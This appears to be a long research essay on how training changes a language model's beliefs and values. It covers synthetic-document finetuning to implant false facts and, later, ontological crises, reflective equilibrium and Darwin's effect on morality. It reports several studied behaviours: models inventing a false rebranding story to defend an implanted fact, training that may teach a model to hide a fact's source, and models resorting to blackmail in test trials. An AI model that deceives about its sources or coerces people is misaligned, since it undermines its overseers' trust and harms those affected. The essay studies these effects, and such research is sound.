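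These experiments don't quite test whether foundational beliefs are especially hard to overturn. The four grades reflect how strongly a claim conflicts with the model's prior knowledge, whereas a belief is foundational because other beliefs depend on it. Only two of the nine egregious claims would overturn much else if true: the cube law, and the claim that the results of arithmetic vary from place to place. The others include claims that New Zealand has a third main island and that honeybees break the sound barrier. A better experiment would compare claims to which a model assigns the same low probability but that differ in how many other beliefs they would change.

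A model that learns the cube law still has many beliefs that fit the old law, such as Jupiter's twelve-year orbit, and no set of documents could correct them all. Each gives the model a reason to doubt the new law when it is told to look for errors. But document-trained models generally kept their false beliefs when the researchers pointed out contradicting facts, often replying only that the matter required "a nuanced understanding". Contradictions may therefore weaken an implanted belief less than repeated reading of the claim strengthens it.

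In a real scientific revolution, the new claim would be true, so the evidence a model encountered later would tend to support it. Experiments with egregious falsehoods may therefore understate how firmly a model could come to hold a true but surprising replacement for a foundational belief.

### Which other beliefs move

*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* looks more closely at the beliefs around an implanted claim. Its author finetuned Llama-3 models with 3 and 8 billion weights on documents about cakes, a nonexistent dwarf planet supposedly discovered in 2024, and mathematics that varies by location. Each claim was paired with 20 statements it should make more likely, their 20 negations, and 20 unrelated statements. For the dwarf planet, one related statement was that schools had updated their science curricula in 2025. A probe gave the probability that the model treated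 each statement as true.

The table shows the change in these probabilities after training.

| False claim | 3B: the claim | 3B: related statements | 8B: the claim | 8B: related statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cakes | +0.53 | +0.27 | +0.38 | −0.02 |
| Dwarf planet | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.09 | −0.06 |
| Mathematics | +0.21 | +0.10 | +0.54 | +0.16 |

In the smaller model, the change spread to related statements each time, but unrelated beliefs moved as well. In the larger model, unrelated beliefs were more stable, but often only the belief in the claim itself changed. The exception was mathematics, the most foundational of the three claims, where belief in the related statements rose by 0.16 and belief in their negations fell by 0.26. With only three claims, this exception could be due to chance. The dwarf planet claim is also a weak test because the smaller model already gave it a probability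 of 0.94 before training.

Related statements that started with a low probability rose the most, and negations that started high fell the most. According to the study, extreme confidence does not make a belief stable. The pattern arises partly because some probabilities had more room to move than others, since one that starts at 0.95 can hardly rise. But an ideal Bayesian reasoner would not usually change its most extreme credences the most. For example, evidence that is four times as likely if a statement is true as if it is false raises a credence of 0.5 to 0.8, but raises one of 0.05 only to 0.17.

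Training on false facts also made true and false statements harder to separate. In the 8B model, the average gap between them fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. In the 3B model, it fell from 0.86 to between 0.76 and 0.79. Much of this effect may come from the text being unfamiliar rather than false. Training the 8B model on mathematics problems, which were not false, also reduced the gap, to 0.75, while training it on ordinary conversations left the gap almost unchanged. This part of the study used only 40 statements, and neither model was large.

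### Losing track of what is real

Document training can also make a model more likely to treat fictional things as real. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents describing hidden behaviours, such as self-promotion, then asked them whether unrelated things were real. Qwen3-14B gave the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, a 3% chance of being real before training and 53% afterwards. For Harry Potter, the figure rose from 1% to 55%. They call this effect *reality drift*.

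Sutradhar and Roger found a milder version of this effect in models trained on one false fact each. The average probability these models gave that invented things existed, such as a mineral called orrenite, rose from 1% to 34%, but their confidence in real things did not fall.

Training on documents also made preferences less decisive. Nutter and colleagues had a model choose between pairs drawn from 500 items and fitted a single scale of preference to its choices. They then calculated how decisive the preferences were, from 0 if every choice was a coin toss to 100 if every choice was certain. Across five false claims, training Qwen3-14B on documents lowered this score from 65.3 to 30.6. This is hard to see as a rational consequence of the new beliefs, because a false fact might give a model reason to change a particular preference, but not to become indecisive in general.

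The damage seems to come mainly from training a finished chat model. Nutter and colleagues also took the *base model*, the version before its assistant training, trained it on the documents and added the resulting change in weights to the finished assistant:

new weights = assistant's weights + change learned by the base model.

They call this *grafting*. It left decisiveness at 60.1 and kept almost all of the model's other abilities, though belief in the false claims reached 82 out of 100 instead of 93. The weaker belief does not explain the benefit, because when Nutter and colleagues stopped ordinary document training early, at a belief score of 84, decisiveness had already fallen to 33.1. A model can therefore take on a false belief without most of this wider damage.

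Slocum and colleagues' models may have been affected less than these figures suggest, because the researchers used tags. In Nutter and colleagues' experiments, adding a tag roughly halved the probability that trained models gave to fictional and made-up things, but it also weakened the behaviour the documents were meant to teach. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that using fewer documents, or mixing in more unrelated text, reduces the bias towards the implanted information in a model's activations.

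### Training a model to believe its prompt

Document training requires a new run for every set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger tried to avoid this by training a single model to treat any fact in a labelled slot of the prompt as its own knowledge. They counted an answer as belief only if the model acted on the fact and did not cite the prompt as its source. On simple questions about facts it had never seen in training, Qwen3-8B met this standard 9% of the time before training, 65% after training on documents about 100 facts, and 86% after training on documents about 10,000 facts.

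The trained models sometimes made up explanations to defend these facts. Sutradhar and Roger told one that Bill Gates had founded Apple in Seattle in 1995, then asked about Apple's own account of its origins in Cupertino in 1976. The model invented a 2006 rebranding and said it had caused the confusion. In Lakatos's terms, this was an adjustment to the protective belt.

These beliefs were still shallower than those from training on a single fact. When a user twice insisted that the fact was wrong, the model maintained it in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. Models trained on the documents for one fact maintained it more often. The results were less encouraging for a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, which acted on the facts about 90% of the time but did so without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time. Sutradhar and Roger conclude that it was mostly following the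 slot rather than believing what was in it.

They also trained the 8-billion-weight model further, rewarding it for using the fact without mentioning the prompt. This raised its resistance to 55%, but the reward may partly have taught it to hide where the fact came from. To check, they used a method that translates activations into words and counted terms such as "false" and "mistaken" among the ten strongest words at each point. Just after reading a false fact, the original model averaged 0.53 such terms and the model trained on documents averaged 0.01. This suggests that the trained model no longer marked the fact as false, although the method can only detect doubts that correspond to words on the list.

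### Reversing an implanted belief

Contrary evidence in the prompt can reverse an implanted belief, at least temporarily. Slocum and colleagues gave document-trained models a simulated web search that returned a true description of the world, and the models' belief in the false facts fell substantially. But when the search returned the false description to a model that had not been trained on the false documents, its belief shifted towards the false facts by a similar amount for most types of fact. Models seem to defer to authoritative text in the prompt whether or not it is true, so the fall in belief is weak evidence that the trained models had reconsidered what they learned in training.

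Further training on other subjects may leave an implanted belief intact. Nutter and colleagues trained a base version of Qwen3-14B on documents that mentioned invented companies and people, then on 200,000 examples of chat, science and programming. The finished model still put the probability that the invented names were real at about 94%, compared with 53% for a model that had not seen the documents. The effect of documents on behaviour may fade more easily. A larger model, which other researchers had trained on documents about good conduct, never resorted to blackmail in tests before its assistant training, but did so in 31.5% of trials afterwards. Without those documents, the model resorted to blackmail in 19% of trials before assistant training and 37% afterwards.

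A developer who has kept the adapter can remove it, which restores the original model exactly if no later training has built on the adapter. This undoes the change without requiring the model to revise anything.

None of these experiments tried to reverse a belief by training the model on new documents that state the original fact. Such an experiment would test something close to the Recovery postulate of AGM theory, which requires an agent that gives up a belief and then regains it to regain the other beliefs it lost as a result. A model that learned the cube law and then relearned the inverse-square law should again give Jupiter's orbital period as twelve years. But if it had learned the 27-year orbit from separate documents, it might keep that belief even after it stopped believing the cube law.

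## How a change of belief can alter what an agent values

The false claims in Slocum and colleagues' experiments, about gravity, cakes and concrete, have few consequences for how anyone ought to behave. Revising a belief that has many such consequences can change what an agent's values require it to do, convince the agent that something it values doesn't exist, or remove its reason for valuing something. Someone who sees only the agent's choices may be unable to tell which of these has happened.

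### New facts, same values

Suppose that an act brings a benefit of 3 and harms fish by 10 if they feel pain. An agent with a credence of p that fish feel pain gives the act an expected value of

3 − 10p.

The agent values the outcome at 3 if fish feel nothing and at −7 if they feel pain. At a credence of 0.1 that fish feel pain, the act's expected value is 2, so the agent goes ahead. If new evidence raises the credence to 0.8, the expected value falls to −5 and the agent refuses. The evidence changes only the agent's derived evaluation of the act, since the agent still cares about the benefit and about pain exactly as much as before.

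As with Arthur Green's occupation, the shift equals the change in credence multiplied by the difference between the two outcomes, 0.7 × (−7 − 3) = −7. A foundational belief about which animals can suffer would affect many such calculations. Overturning it could reverse an agent's views on fishing, farming and medical research. This reversal might look like a moral conversion even if the agent's basic values all stayed the same.

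The number of reversed choices is also a poor measure of how far the agent's beliefs have moved. In the fish example, the choice flips at a credence of 0.3, so a rise from 0.28 to 0.32 reverses it, but a rise from 0.4 to 0.9 does not.

The philosopher David Hume argued in Book III of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740) that reason can influence conduct in only two ways. It can reveal that something people care about exists, such as pain in fish, or it can show them how to get what they want. His example is a man who sees a fruit in the distance, wrongly expects it to be delicious, and then chooses the wrong way to reach it. Hume thought that neither mistake reflected badly on the man's character. By the same reasoning, an agent that harms fish because it underestimates their capacity for pain needs better information, and its values don't have to change.

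### When the valued thing disappears

The fish calculation works only if the agent can tell how much pain each possible outcome contains. A new theory may describe the world in terms that the agent's values don't apply to. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the physicist Max Tegmark imagines an AI whose goal is to get as many human souls as possible into heaven. It encourages compassion and church attendance until it learns that there are no souls. After that, its goal gives it no reason to prefer one act to another.

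An agent's *ontology* is the set of things and states it uses to describe the world, and its *utility function* gives each state a number for how good it is. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gave the name *ontological crisis* to the problem an agent faces when it adopts a new ontology but its utility function still applies only to the old one. In the paper's example, an agent has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not fundamental, its new ontology may not include them at all.

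A designer could avoid the problem by defining the goal over the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same whatever theory the agent holds. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent want it to change the world, and an agent with this goal might manipulate its inputs instead.

He proposed translating the utility function. Call the old ontology O₀ and the new one O₁. A map φ turns each new state s′ into a probability distribution over old states s, and the value of s′ is then the average

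U₁(s′) = Σₛ φ(s | s′) · U₀(s).

To choose φ, de Blanc considered models with a finite number of hidden states. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. A matrix A gives the probability of each sensory input in each state. He also introduced a map from old states to new ones and wrote it φ⁻¹, though it need not be an exact inverse. Good maps should allow each model to simulate the other:

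- **φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ.** Translating a new state into the old ontology, taking the action there and translating the result back should give the same answer as taking the action in the new ontology.
- **φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ should be close to T₀ˣ.** This is the same test in the opposite direction.
- **A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ to A₀.** The two models should predict the same sensory inputs.

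De Blanc measured each mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. A program then searched for the maps with the smallest total mismatch. This criterion depends on how the two models behave, not on what the agent values.

He tested it on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four places. The agent can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so the fourth place has a value of 1 and the others have 0. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places. The best map from ten runs of the search was approximately this:

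| New place | Matching old place | Translated value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with equal probability | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

The agent keeps its goal and walks to the right end of the longer corridor. This works partly because the agent can see the right end in both ontologies. If its goal had been to stand in the old second place, the same map would assign a value of 1 to the new second place and about 0.5 to the new third place, although the agent had never given any place a partial value. The map is also less accurate in the middle of the corridor. If we translate the new third place into the old ontology, step right and translate back, we get a probability of only 36% for the new fourth place, where the agent would actually be, and 50% for the right end.

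The old goal is also ambiguous. In the four-place corridor, the right end was also the fourth place from the left. De Blanc allows, as a slightly strained alternative, that the agent might stand one step short of the new right end. A programmer who gave the old fourth place a value of 1 could have meant either description, and the utility function doesn't show which, just as the traveller's belief set didn't include her reasons.

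De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for finite models with the same sensors and actions, and the search takes too long for large ontologies. He leaves continuous models, time steps of different lengths and large structured ontologies to others, and suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values.

### Diamonds, warmth and temperature

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, considers an agent whose goal seems easy to define. The agent has to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, which consists of carbon atoms that each bond to four others. Suppose its programmers know nothing of nuclear physics and build it to consider only universes in which atoms have no parts. When it sees evidence of quantum mechanics, it cannot conclude that its picture of atoms was wrong. The simplest explanation it can consider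 is that a giant computer, built from indivisible atoms, is simulating quantum physics and sending the results to the agent's camera. The agent would then try to make diamond in the universe outside the simulation and ignore the diamonds around it.

The sensible response would be to treat a nucleus with six protons as a carbon atom and keep pursuing the same goal. Arbital calls this *utility rebinding* and gives no formula for it. But carbon-14 has six protons and two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, and the old goal does not determine whether it counts. People face a similar question about chimpanzees once they think of a mind as having parts, since chimpanzees have only some of the parts of a human mind. They could know every relevant fact about chimpanzee brains and still have to decide how much to care about chimpanzees. Translating a value into a new ontology can therefore require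 a new value judgment.

The article suggests that the agent could search its new model for anything with the structure of diamond, or for whatever causes pictures of diamonds. It could also ask its programmers, if it can still identify them in a model that describes the world as quantum fields.

A reader commenting below the article objects that the problem arises only from the choice of example, because no sensible designer would define diamond inside a fixed model of physics. An agent that had learned from experience what "diamond" or "programmer" refers to could use the same ability again after its model of physics changed. This is a good objection for language models, since they learn such words from many kinds of text and nobody gives them a utility function over atoms. It does not resolve the cases of carbon-14 or chimpanzees, where past use of the word does not settle the answer. In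 the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong places such cases on a scale, from a car in a new colour, which is obviously still a car, to an extreme change of ontology, after which it may be unclear how to extend a concept at all.

People seem to avoid most ontological crises by never fully changing their ontology. Wei Dai argues this in *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012), which begins with a robot that collects loose change around a house. A prankster replaces its model of everyday objects with particle physics, and the robot crashes because its utility function can't process the new inputs. People who learn physics keep their everyday picture of themselves, other people and inanimate matter, and use physics only for particular problems, so they can care about pain without deciding which patterns of particles count as pain. Language models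 learned from what people wrote, so they may well do the same. Wei Dai doubts that this approach would work in a future with copied or merged minds, and thinks there may be no principled way to translate human values into a new ontology.

LessWrong's entry *ontological crisis* gives a believer's loss of faith in God as a clear human example. Wei Dai thinks it is a mild case at most, because the believer's ontology still contains the same people and objects.

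Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* describes people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could decide that warmth was an illusion and stop caring about it, or they could value the motion as they had valued warmth. An agent that had fully settled on either attitude would be consistent and would not want to change, so a confused person cannot choose between the two by trying to be consistent. The article recommends keeping the value by default and applying it to whatever the valued thing turns out to consist of.

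This advice does not apply to every theory about the valued thing. Someone who accepted Lavoisier's theory that heat is a weightless fluid called caloric might have come to value caloric. When she learned that caloric did not exist, she could look for the nearest substitute, perhaps electricity, but that would be strange. It makes more sense to return to the liking for warmth she had before she adopted the theory and apply it to moving particles.

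In some cases a new theory is guaranteed to have room for an old concept. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two models that make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them by different hidden variables. They call a hidden variable in the old model a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

- Once we know its value, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
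- We can work out its value from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

If both conditions hold and the new model's hidden variables fully explain the connection between X₁ and X₂, then those variables determine the old concept. Everything the two observations have in common must pass through the new variables, and that includes the old concept. The second condition is necessary because the new model might use X₁ or X₂ itself as its hidden variable, so the old concept has to be recoverable from each of them.

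The temperature of a gas at equilibrium nearly meets both conditions. We can measure it in any small region, and once we know it, the exact state of one region tells us almost nothing more about a distant one. De Blanc's temperature-keeping agent could therefore express its goal in quantum terms, as long as the new physics made the same predictions about the gas. Real concepts rarely meet the conditions exactly, but the theorem allows for small errors.

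Wentworth and Lorell prove that a translation exists, but the agent still has to find it, and the proof doesn't ensure that the agent will keep valuing what it finds. The theorem also doesn't apply to souls, since nobody can determine the state of a soul from two separate observations.

### When a belief justified the value

Suppose a courtier began to obey a king because she believed he was the rightful heir, and now regards obeying him as good in itself. Then she learns that he is an impostor. The king and his commands still exist, so she has no ontological crisis, and obeying him has the same practical effects as before. But his commands have lost the authority that was her reason for valuing obedience.

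A famous remark by Hume gives us reason to doubt that a factual belief alone could have justified her value. He noticed that writers on morality would reason about what *is* the case and then, without explanation, start writing about what *ought* to be. He asked them to explain how an "ought" could follow from premises containing only an "is", which seemed to him "altogether inconceivable". If we examine a murder, he wrote, we find motives, passions and thoughts, but we do not find its wrongness until we notice our own disapproval.

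On this view, "he is the rightful heir" implies "I ought to obey him" only if we add that people ought to obey rightful heirs. The courtier is then in the same position as the agent that learned about fish. She keeps her basic value, obedience to rightful heirs, but discovers that it does not apply to this man. A follower of Hume can give the same account of any value that seems to rest on a fact, and conclude that no factual discovery by itself refutes a basic value.

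A good reply is that a fact can remove the support for a value without implying anything about what people ought to do, just as the news about the guidebook removed the support for the traveller's beliefs. Someone might believe revenge is a duty because she trusts the elders who taught her this. If she learns that they made up the duty to win their own feud, she has lost her reason to accept it, although their motives do not show that revenge is wrong. Peter Singer has made a similar case against some moral intuitions, arguing that evolution produced them in circumstances that no longer exist.

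Hume's followers can answer that even this argument needs the norm that people should not trust convictions from bad sources. It does, but the same norm applies to factual claims in a guidebook, so it is hardly a moral value. The argument works best against values that people accept on someone's authority. It is weaker against a concern about suffering, which most people do not hold because of any particular fact.

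The gap between "is" and "ought" concerns what follows logically from facts, but an agent's values can change without a valid argument. Hume thought that morality came from feeling, and facts can arouse feelings. Training a language model to believe a new fact adjusts weights that may also produce its value judgments, so those judgments may change too, even if the fact doesn't logically imply that they should.

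An agent that loses the justification for a value still has to decide what to do with the value. Arbital discusses someone who believes an act is good if and only if God wants it, and who then stops believing in God. She could despair of morality, attach her theory to the nearest thing to a God she can find, or return to the moral feelings she had before she adopted the theory. The last option seems the most attractive, as it did with caloric. But discarding every value with a factual mistake in its history might also mean discarding a belief in equal rights, which some people came to hold partly because they thought God had created all souls equal.

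### When a value counts against a belief

In the examples so far, the agent has always kept the new belief and revised her values to fit it. In the method that the philosopher John Rawls called *reflective equilibrium*, she may instead keep a value and reject the belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, a person starts with her considered judgments about right and wrong, looks for principles that would explain them, and revises both until they agree. In the *wide* version, which Rawls preferred, she also considers background theories, including those of psychology, biology and economics. Her firmest convictions, such as that religious intolerance is unjust, are "provisional fixed points". She could give them up, but she can also reject a theory or principle because it conflicts with them.

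Suppose that someone reads a new theory of consciousness and finds that she holds three claims that cannot all be true:

- Newborn babies cannot feel pain (the new theory).
- It is wrong to injure a being only if the injury causes it pain (a moral principle).
- It is wrong to injure a newborn baby for no reason (a firm conviction).

Suppose her credence, or degree of confidence, is 0.6 in the theory, 0.7 in the principle and 0.99 in the conviction. If the claims were independent before she noticed the conflict, ruling out the case where all three are true lowers these figures to 0.32, 0.49 and 0.98. Her credence in the theory falls by nearly half, while her credence in the conviction hardly changes. If the evidence for the theory had been strong enough for a credence of 0.99, she would end up with 0.97 for both the theory and the conviction, and 0.04 for the principle. She would then keep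 the theory and the conviction, and conclude that injuring someone can be wrong for reasons other than pain.

Reflective equilibrium is therefore closer to semi-revision than to AGM theory, whose success postulate would oblige her to accept the new theory.

Letting a value lower the credence in a scientific theory risks wishful thinking. The conviction about babies is a reason to doubt the theory only if it reflects evidence the theory has missed, such as how babies react to injury. Otherwise, the principle should give way instead. Norman Daniels, who developed Rawls's method, proposed a related restriction, that the judgments supporting a moral principle must not also be the basis for the background theories that support it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who is convinced that nobody should be very badly off. She adopts the view that people are never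 responsible for their choices because it fits this conviction, then cites that view as a further argument for helping the badly off. The view adds no support to her case, because she adopted it on the basis of the conviction she began with.

Critics point out that two people can follow the method of reflective equilibrium carefully and reach different results. Rawls accepted that even one person's result may depend on her starting judgments and the course of her reflection. Someone who starts out convinced that random killing is a duty may end up with a coherent and monstrous set of principles. Most supporters of the method don't exclude starting judgments that rest on factual errors, because they expect reflection to find those errors. That is a reasonable hope for someone who can remember why she holds a value, but a language model may have no record of where its values came from. Most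 accounts of the method are also too vague to program. Beisbart, Betz and Brun, in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, offer a formal model that treats an agent's commitments and the theory that systematises them as separate components.

### Telling the cases apart

If an agent stops harming fish, that does not necessarily mean it has changed its mind about whether they feel pain. Suppose its credence that they do stays at 0.1, but the weight it gives to their pain rises from 10 to 80. The expected value of harming them is then 3 − 80(0.1) = −5. It would also be −5 if the weight had stayed at 10 and the credence had risen to 0.8, so the agent's choice alone doesn't show whether its values or its beliefs changed.

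An experimenter can separate them by asking how good the act would be if fish certainly felt pain. The agent with the new belief answers −7, as it would have done before. The agent with the new value answers −77. The same kind of question, put to a model both before and after training on a new belief, would help to distinguish all the cases:

| What changed | Before training, when asked to suppose that the new belief is true | After training |
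|---|---|---|
| Only a derived evaluation | The model already gives the verdict it will later reach. | Its answers to "suppose" questions are the same as before. |
| The valued thing disappeared | It has no settled verdict, and its answers vary with the wording. | It gives its old answers about a world with souls, but answers inconsistently about a world without them. |
| The value lost its justification | It may keep the value, as a courtier might vow to obey even an impostor. | It gives up the value, along with others that had the same justification, and keeps those with separate support. |

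When only a derived evaluation has changed, the experimenter can also predict its new size. Suppose the model valued an act's two possible outcomes at 3 and −7 before training. If its credence in the second outcome is 0.8 after training, it should value the act at 0.2(3) + 0.8(−7) = −5. A result far from −5 would suggest that the model's values had changed too. The experimenter could estimate the credence with Smolin and Wilder's method, which infers one credence from many answers.

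Training can also disturb values in ways unrelated to the content of the new belief, like the general loss of decisiveness that Nutter and colleagues found. Researchers could measure how much of the change comes from the training itself by training a control model in the same way on a claim unrelated to the value, such as the right temperature for baking cakes.

Reversing the belief would further test whether it caused the change in values. If the courtier learns that the king was the rightful heir after all, she regains her reason to obey him and should value obedience again. If training had simply damaged that value, there would be no reason to expect it to recover. Experimenters would need to test a language model's choices as well as its answers to hypothetical questions, because a model can reason well about a supposition in its prompt without acting on the same claim elsewhere.

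## Whether overturned scientific beliefs changed human values

People are the only agents with a long record of losing foundational beliefs. Most of these losses had little to do with morality. For example, the chemical revolution put no moral duties in doubt, because nobody had based any on phlogiston. Darwin's theory of evolution did bear on morality, because many Victorians believed that God had given people their conscience, and Darwin explained conscience without God.

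### Darwin's account of conscience

Darwin argued in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that any animal with strong social instincts would develop a conscience once it became intelligent enough. In his account, social instincts such as sympathy are always present, while desires such as hunger or revenge are strong but brief. After giving in to a brief desire, a man remembers what he did, compares it with the social instinct that has outlasted the desire, and feels regret. Once people can speak, they also tell one another what behavior they expect, and habit strengthens the social instincts.

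Darwin did not think that every social animal that became as intelligent as humans would share human morality. If people grew up under the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters.

This alarmed some of his readers. The geologist William Boyd Dawkins reviewed the book for the *Edinburgh Review* in *Darwin on the Descent of Man*. He predicted that if the human mind had evolved from animal minds, most serious people would have to give up their motives for living virtuously "as founded on a mistake". The reformer Frances Power Cobbe objected that being right and being useful to the species are different things, so a morality based on usefulness could permit any cruelty. In 1883 she recalled warning Darwin that his doctrine would "sound the knell of the virtue of mankind"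 if people generally accepted it.

Dawkins and Cobbe claimed that people would lose their justification for being good and that they would behave worse. Either claim could be true without the other.

### What happened to the justification

The philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that Darwin's theory weakened the justification for moral judgments much less than its critics feared. In *The Theory of Evolution in Its Application to Practice*, Sidgwick (1876) considered the argument that moral judgments are unreliable because they developed out of something more primitive. He replied that every human faculty developed that way, including the reasoning that led to the theory of evolution, so the argument would undermine its own premises. He added that a faculty's late appearance doesn't make it less reliable, since people grasped higher mathematics long after they had a moral sense, and few truths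 are more secure than those of mathematics.

Sidgwick accepted that an important function of the moral sense is to enforce habits any society needs to survive. But he thought only utilitarianism, which judges acts by the happiness they produce, satisfactorily explained what "good" means.

Darwin's ally Thomas Huxley argued in his lecture *Evolution and Ethics* (1893) that evolution produced cruelty as well as kindness, so the fact that a feeling evolved is no reason to act on it. He was applying the distinction between "is" and "ought". He concluded that society makes moral progress by resisting the struggle for existence, and should not imitate it. Huxley did not explain where morality gets its authority, but on his view Darwin's theory had not weakened it.

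Without the religious justification, however, Sidgwick could not reconcile duty with rational self-interest. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he found that he could not prove that doing one's duty is always in one's own interest, unless something like a just God makes sure that it is. He admitted this and continued to believe in both.

### What happened to conduct

Several Victorians who lost their faith kept a strict sense of duty. Sidgwick resigned his Cambridge fellowship in 1869 because it required him to affirm the doctrines of the Church of England, which he could no longer honestly do. According to her friend Frederic Myers, the novelist George Eliot called God inconceivable and immortality unbelievable, but duty "peremptory and absolute". However, these were exceptional people, and most Victorians left no record of what they believed about the origin of conscience or how those beliefs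 affected them.

Cobbe wrote that ten years of observation had made her more certain that the doctrine paralysed moral activity, but this was only her impression. The historian V. A. C. Gatrell found that recorded theft and violence in England fell between the 1850s and 1914, which seems to contradict her. But policing, wages and schooling all changed in those years, and her prediction was about a society that had generally accepted Darwin's account of morality, which England had not.

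Eugenics is the best evidence that Darwinism changed conduct. Darwin's cousin Francis Galton proposed improving the human population through selective breeding, and in 1907 Indiana passed a law to sterilise people it considered unfit. Darwin had written that people could not suppress their sympathy for the weak without damaging "the noblest part of our nature". Some eugenicists may have cared less about the weak than earlier generations did. Others may have shared the common concern for the health of future generations but held false beliefs about heredity. For this second group, only a derived evaluation, one that depends on factual beliefs, would have changed. The laws alone don't show which explanation is right.

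The historical evidence on conduct is very weak. It counts against a sudden moral collapse but can't rule out a slow change in either direction.

### Street's debunking argument

Sidgwick showed that an evolutionary origin does not by itself make a belief unreliable. The philosopher Sharon Street made a more specific argument in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). She argued against *realism* about value, the view that some value judgments are true whatever anyone thinks or feels about them.

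Street starts from the premise that natural selection strongly influenced what people value. For example, parents who felt they had reason to care for their children left more descendants than parents who did not. A realist then has two options:

- **Selection had nothing to do with the truth about value.** In that case, it would be a remarkable coincidence if selection had led people to the truth. Street compares this to hoping to reach Bermuda in a boat steered only by wind and tides.
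- **Selection favoured people who recognised the truth about value.** Street considers this poor science, because there is a simpler explanation. Parents who care for their children have more surviving children, whether or not caring for them is good in the realist's sense.

We can put the first option in terms of credences. Suppose that selection would have given people a certain conviction with a probability of 0.9 if it were true, and also 0.9 if it were false. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that the conviction is true are then

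new odds = old odds × 0.9 / 0.9,

so the fact that people have the conviction is no evidence for it.

Sidgwick's comparison with mathematics does not answer this argument. If someone saw three lions enter a cave and two leave, and concluded that the cave was empty, the third lion might eat him. We therefore have to assume that three minus two is one to explain why counting correctly helped, but we don't seem to need any moral truth to explain why loving one's children helped.

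The realist David Enoch replied in 2010 that if survival is generally good, the match between people's evolved attitudes and what is good is no coincidence. Selection gave people attitudes that helped them survive, so those attitudes tend to favour something good, even if nobody ever detected its goodness. One objection is that Enoch assumes a value judgment to defend value judgments. His supporters can answer that we cannot check any basic faculty without relying on it, as when we test our eyesight by looking at things.

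This reply shows that a realist can hold a consistent position, but it provides little evidence that human values are correct. Darwin's imagined bees could likewise assume that killing their brothers is good, observe that selection favoured this belief, and conclude that their moral sense is reliable.

Street rejects realism and holds that what is valuable depends on what people value. She does not suggest that anyone should stop caring for their children. Someone persuaded by her argument would change their view of what makes a value correct, but could keep all their values.

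### Experiments on belief in free will

Researchers cannot run a controlled experiment on how Darwinism affected people's values, but they can run one on belief in free will. Many other beliefs seem to depend on this one, since people commonly think nobody deserves blame for something they could not help.

In *The Value of Believing in Free Will*, Vohs and Schooler (2008) had 30 students read a passage by the biologist Francis Crick. Half read that free will is an illusion, and the others read about consciousness. All the students then did 20 arithmetic problems on a computer. The researchers told them that a fault would make the answer appear unless they pressed the space bar, and asked them to solve the problems honestly. Students who had read the passage against free will let the answer appear 14.0 times on average, compared with 9.7 times for the others.

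In this test, a student could cheat by doing nothing, so the passage might only have made people passive. In a second experiment, with 122 students, some spent a minute thinking about each of 15 statements against free will. They then took a test, marked it themselves, shredded it and paid themselves a dollar for each correct answer. They took more money than students who had read other statements, and more than students whose tests the experimenter marked. Vohs and Schooler knew only the total each group took, so one or two people in a group could have done all the cheating.

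Other researchers then tried to reproduce these results with far more people. In *This Isn't the Free Will Worth Looking For*, Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) gave some participants the chance to steal up to a dollar from a stranger. In *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?*, Nadelhoffer, Shepard and colleagues (2020) ran five studies, three of which had participants mark their own tests. In *Many Labs 5*, Buttrick and colleagues (2020) repeated the first experiment with both the earlier materials and an easier text.

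Each effect in the table is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. Nadelhoffer and colleagues calculated the figures for the original experiments.

| Experiment | People | Fall in belief in free will | Rise in cheating or stealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vohs and Schooler, first | 30 | 1.20 | 0.88 |
| Vohs and Schooler, second | 122 | 1.46 | 0.84 |
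| Monroe and colleagues, first | 1,080 (363 could steal) | 0.21 | None detected |
| Nadelhoffer and colleagues, second | 283 | None detected | None detected |
| Nadelhoffer and colleagues, third | 268 | None detected | None detected |
| Nadelhoffer and colleagues, fifth | 982 | 0.15 | None detected |
| Buttrick and colleagues | 621 | None detected | None detected |

In the largest test of cheating, people who had read the statements against free will claimed 9.88 correct answers out of 15 on average, compared with 10.11 in the control group. Given the variation between people, the statements are unlikely to have raised the average claim by more than about 0.2 answers.

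*Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences* (Genschow, Cracco and colleagues, including Schooler, 2022) combined the results of 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. On average, the experiments lowered belief in free will by 0.29 standard deviations. Antisocial behaviour rose by 0.33 in the 23 experiments that measured it, but the smallest studies tended to report the largest effects, which often happens when researchers publish only their successes. Two standard corrections for this bias each reduced the effect to zero. The average effect in the eight experiments on cheating was 0.39, but the estimate was so uncertain that the true effect could have been zero even before any correction.

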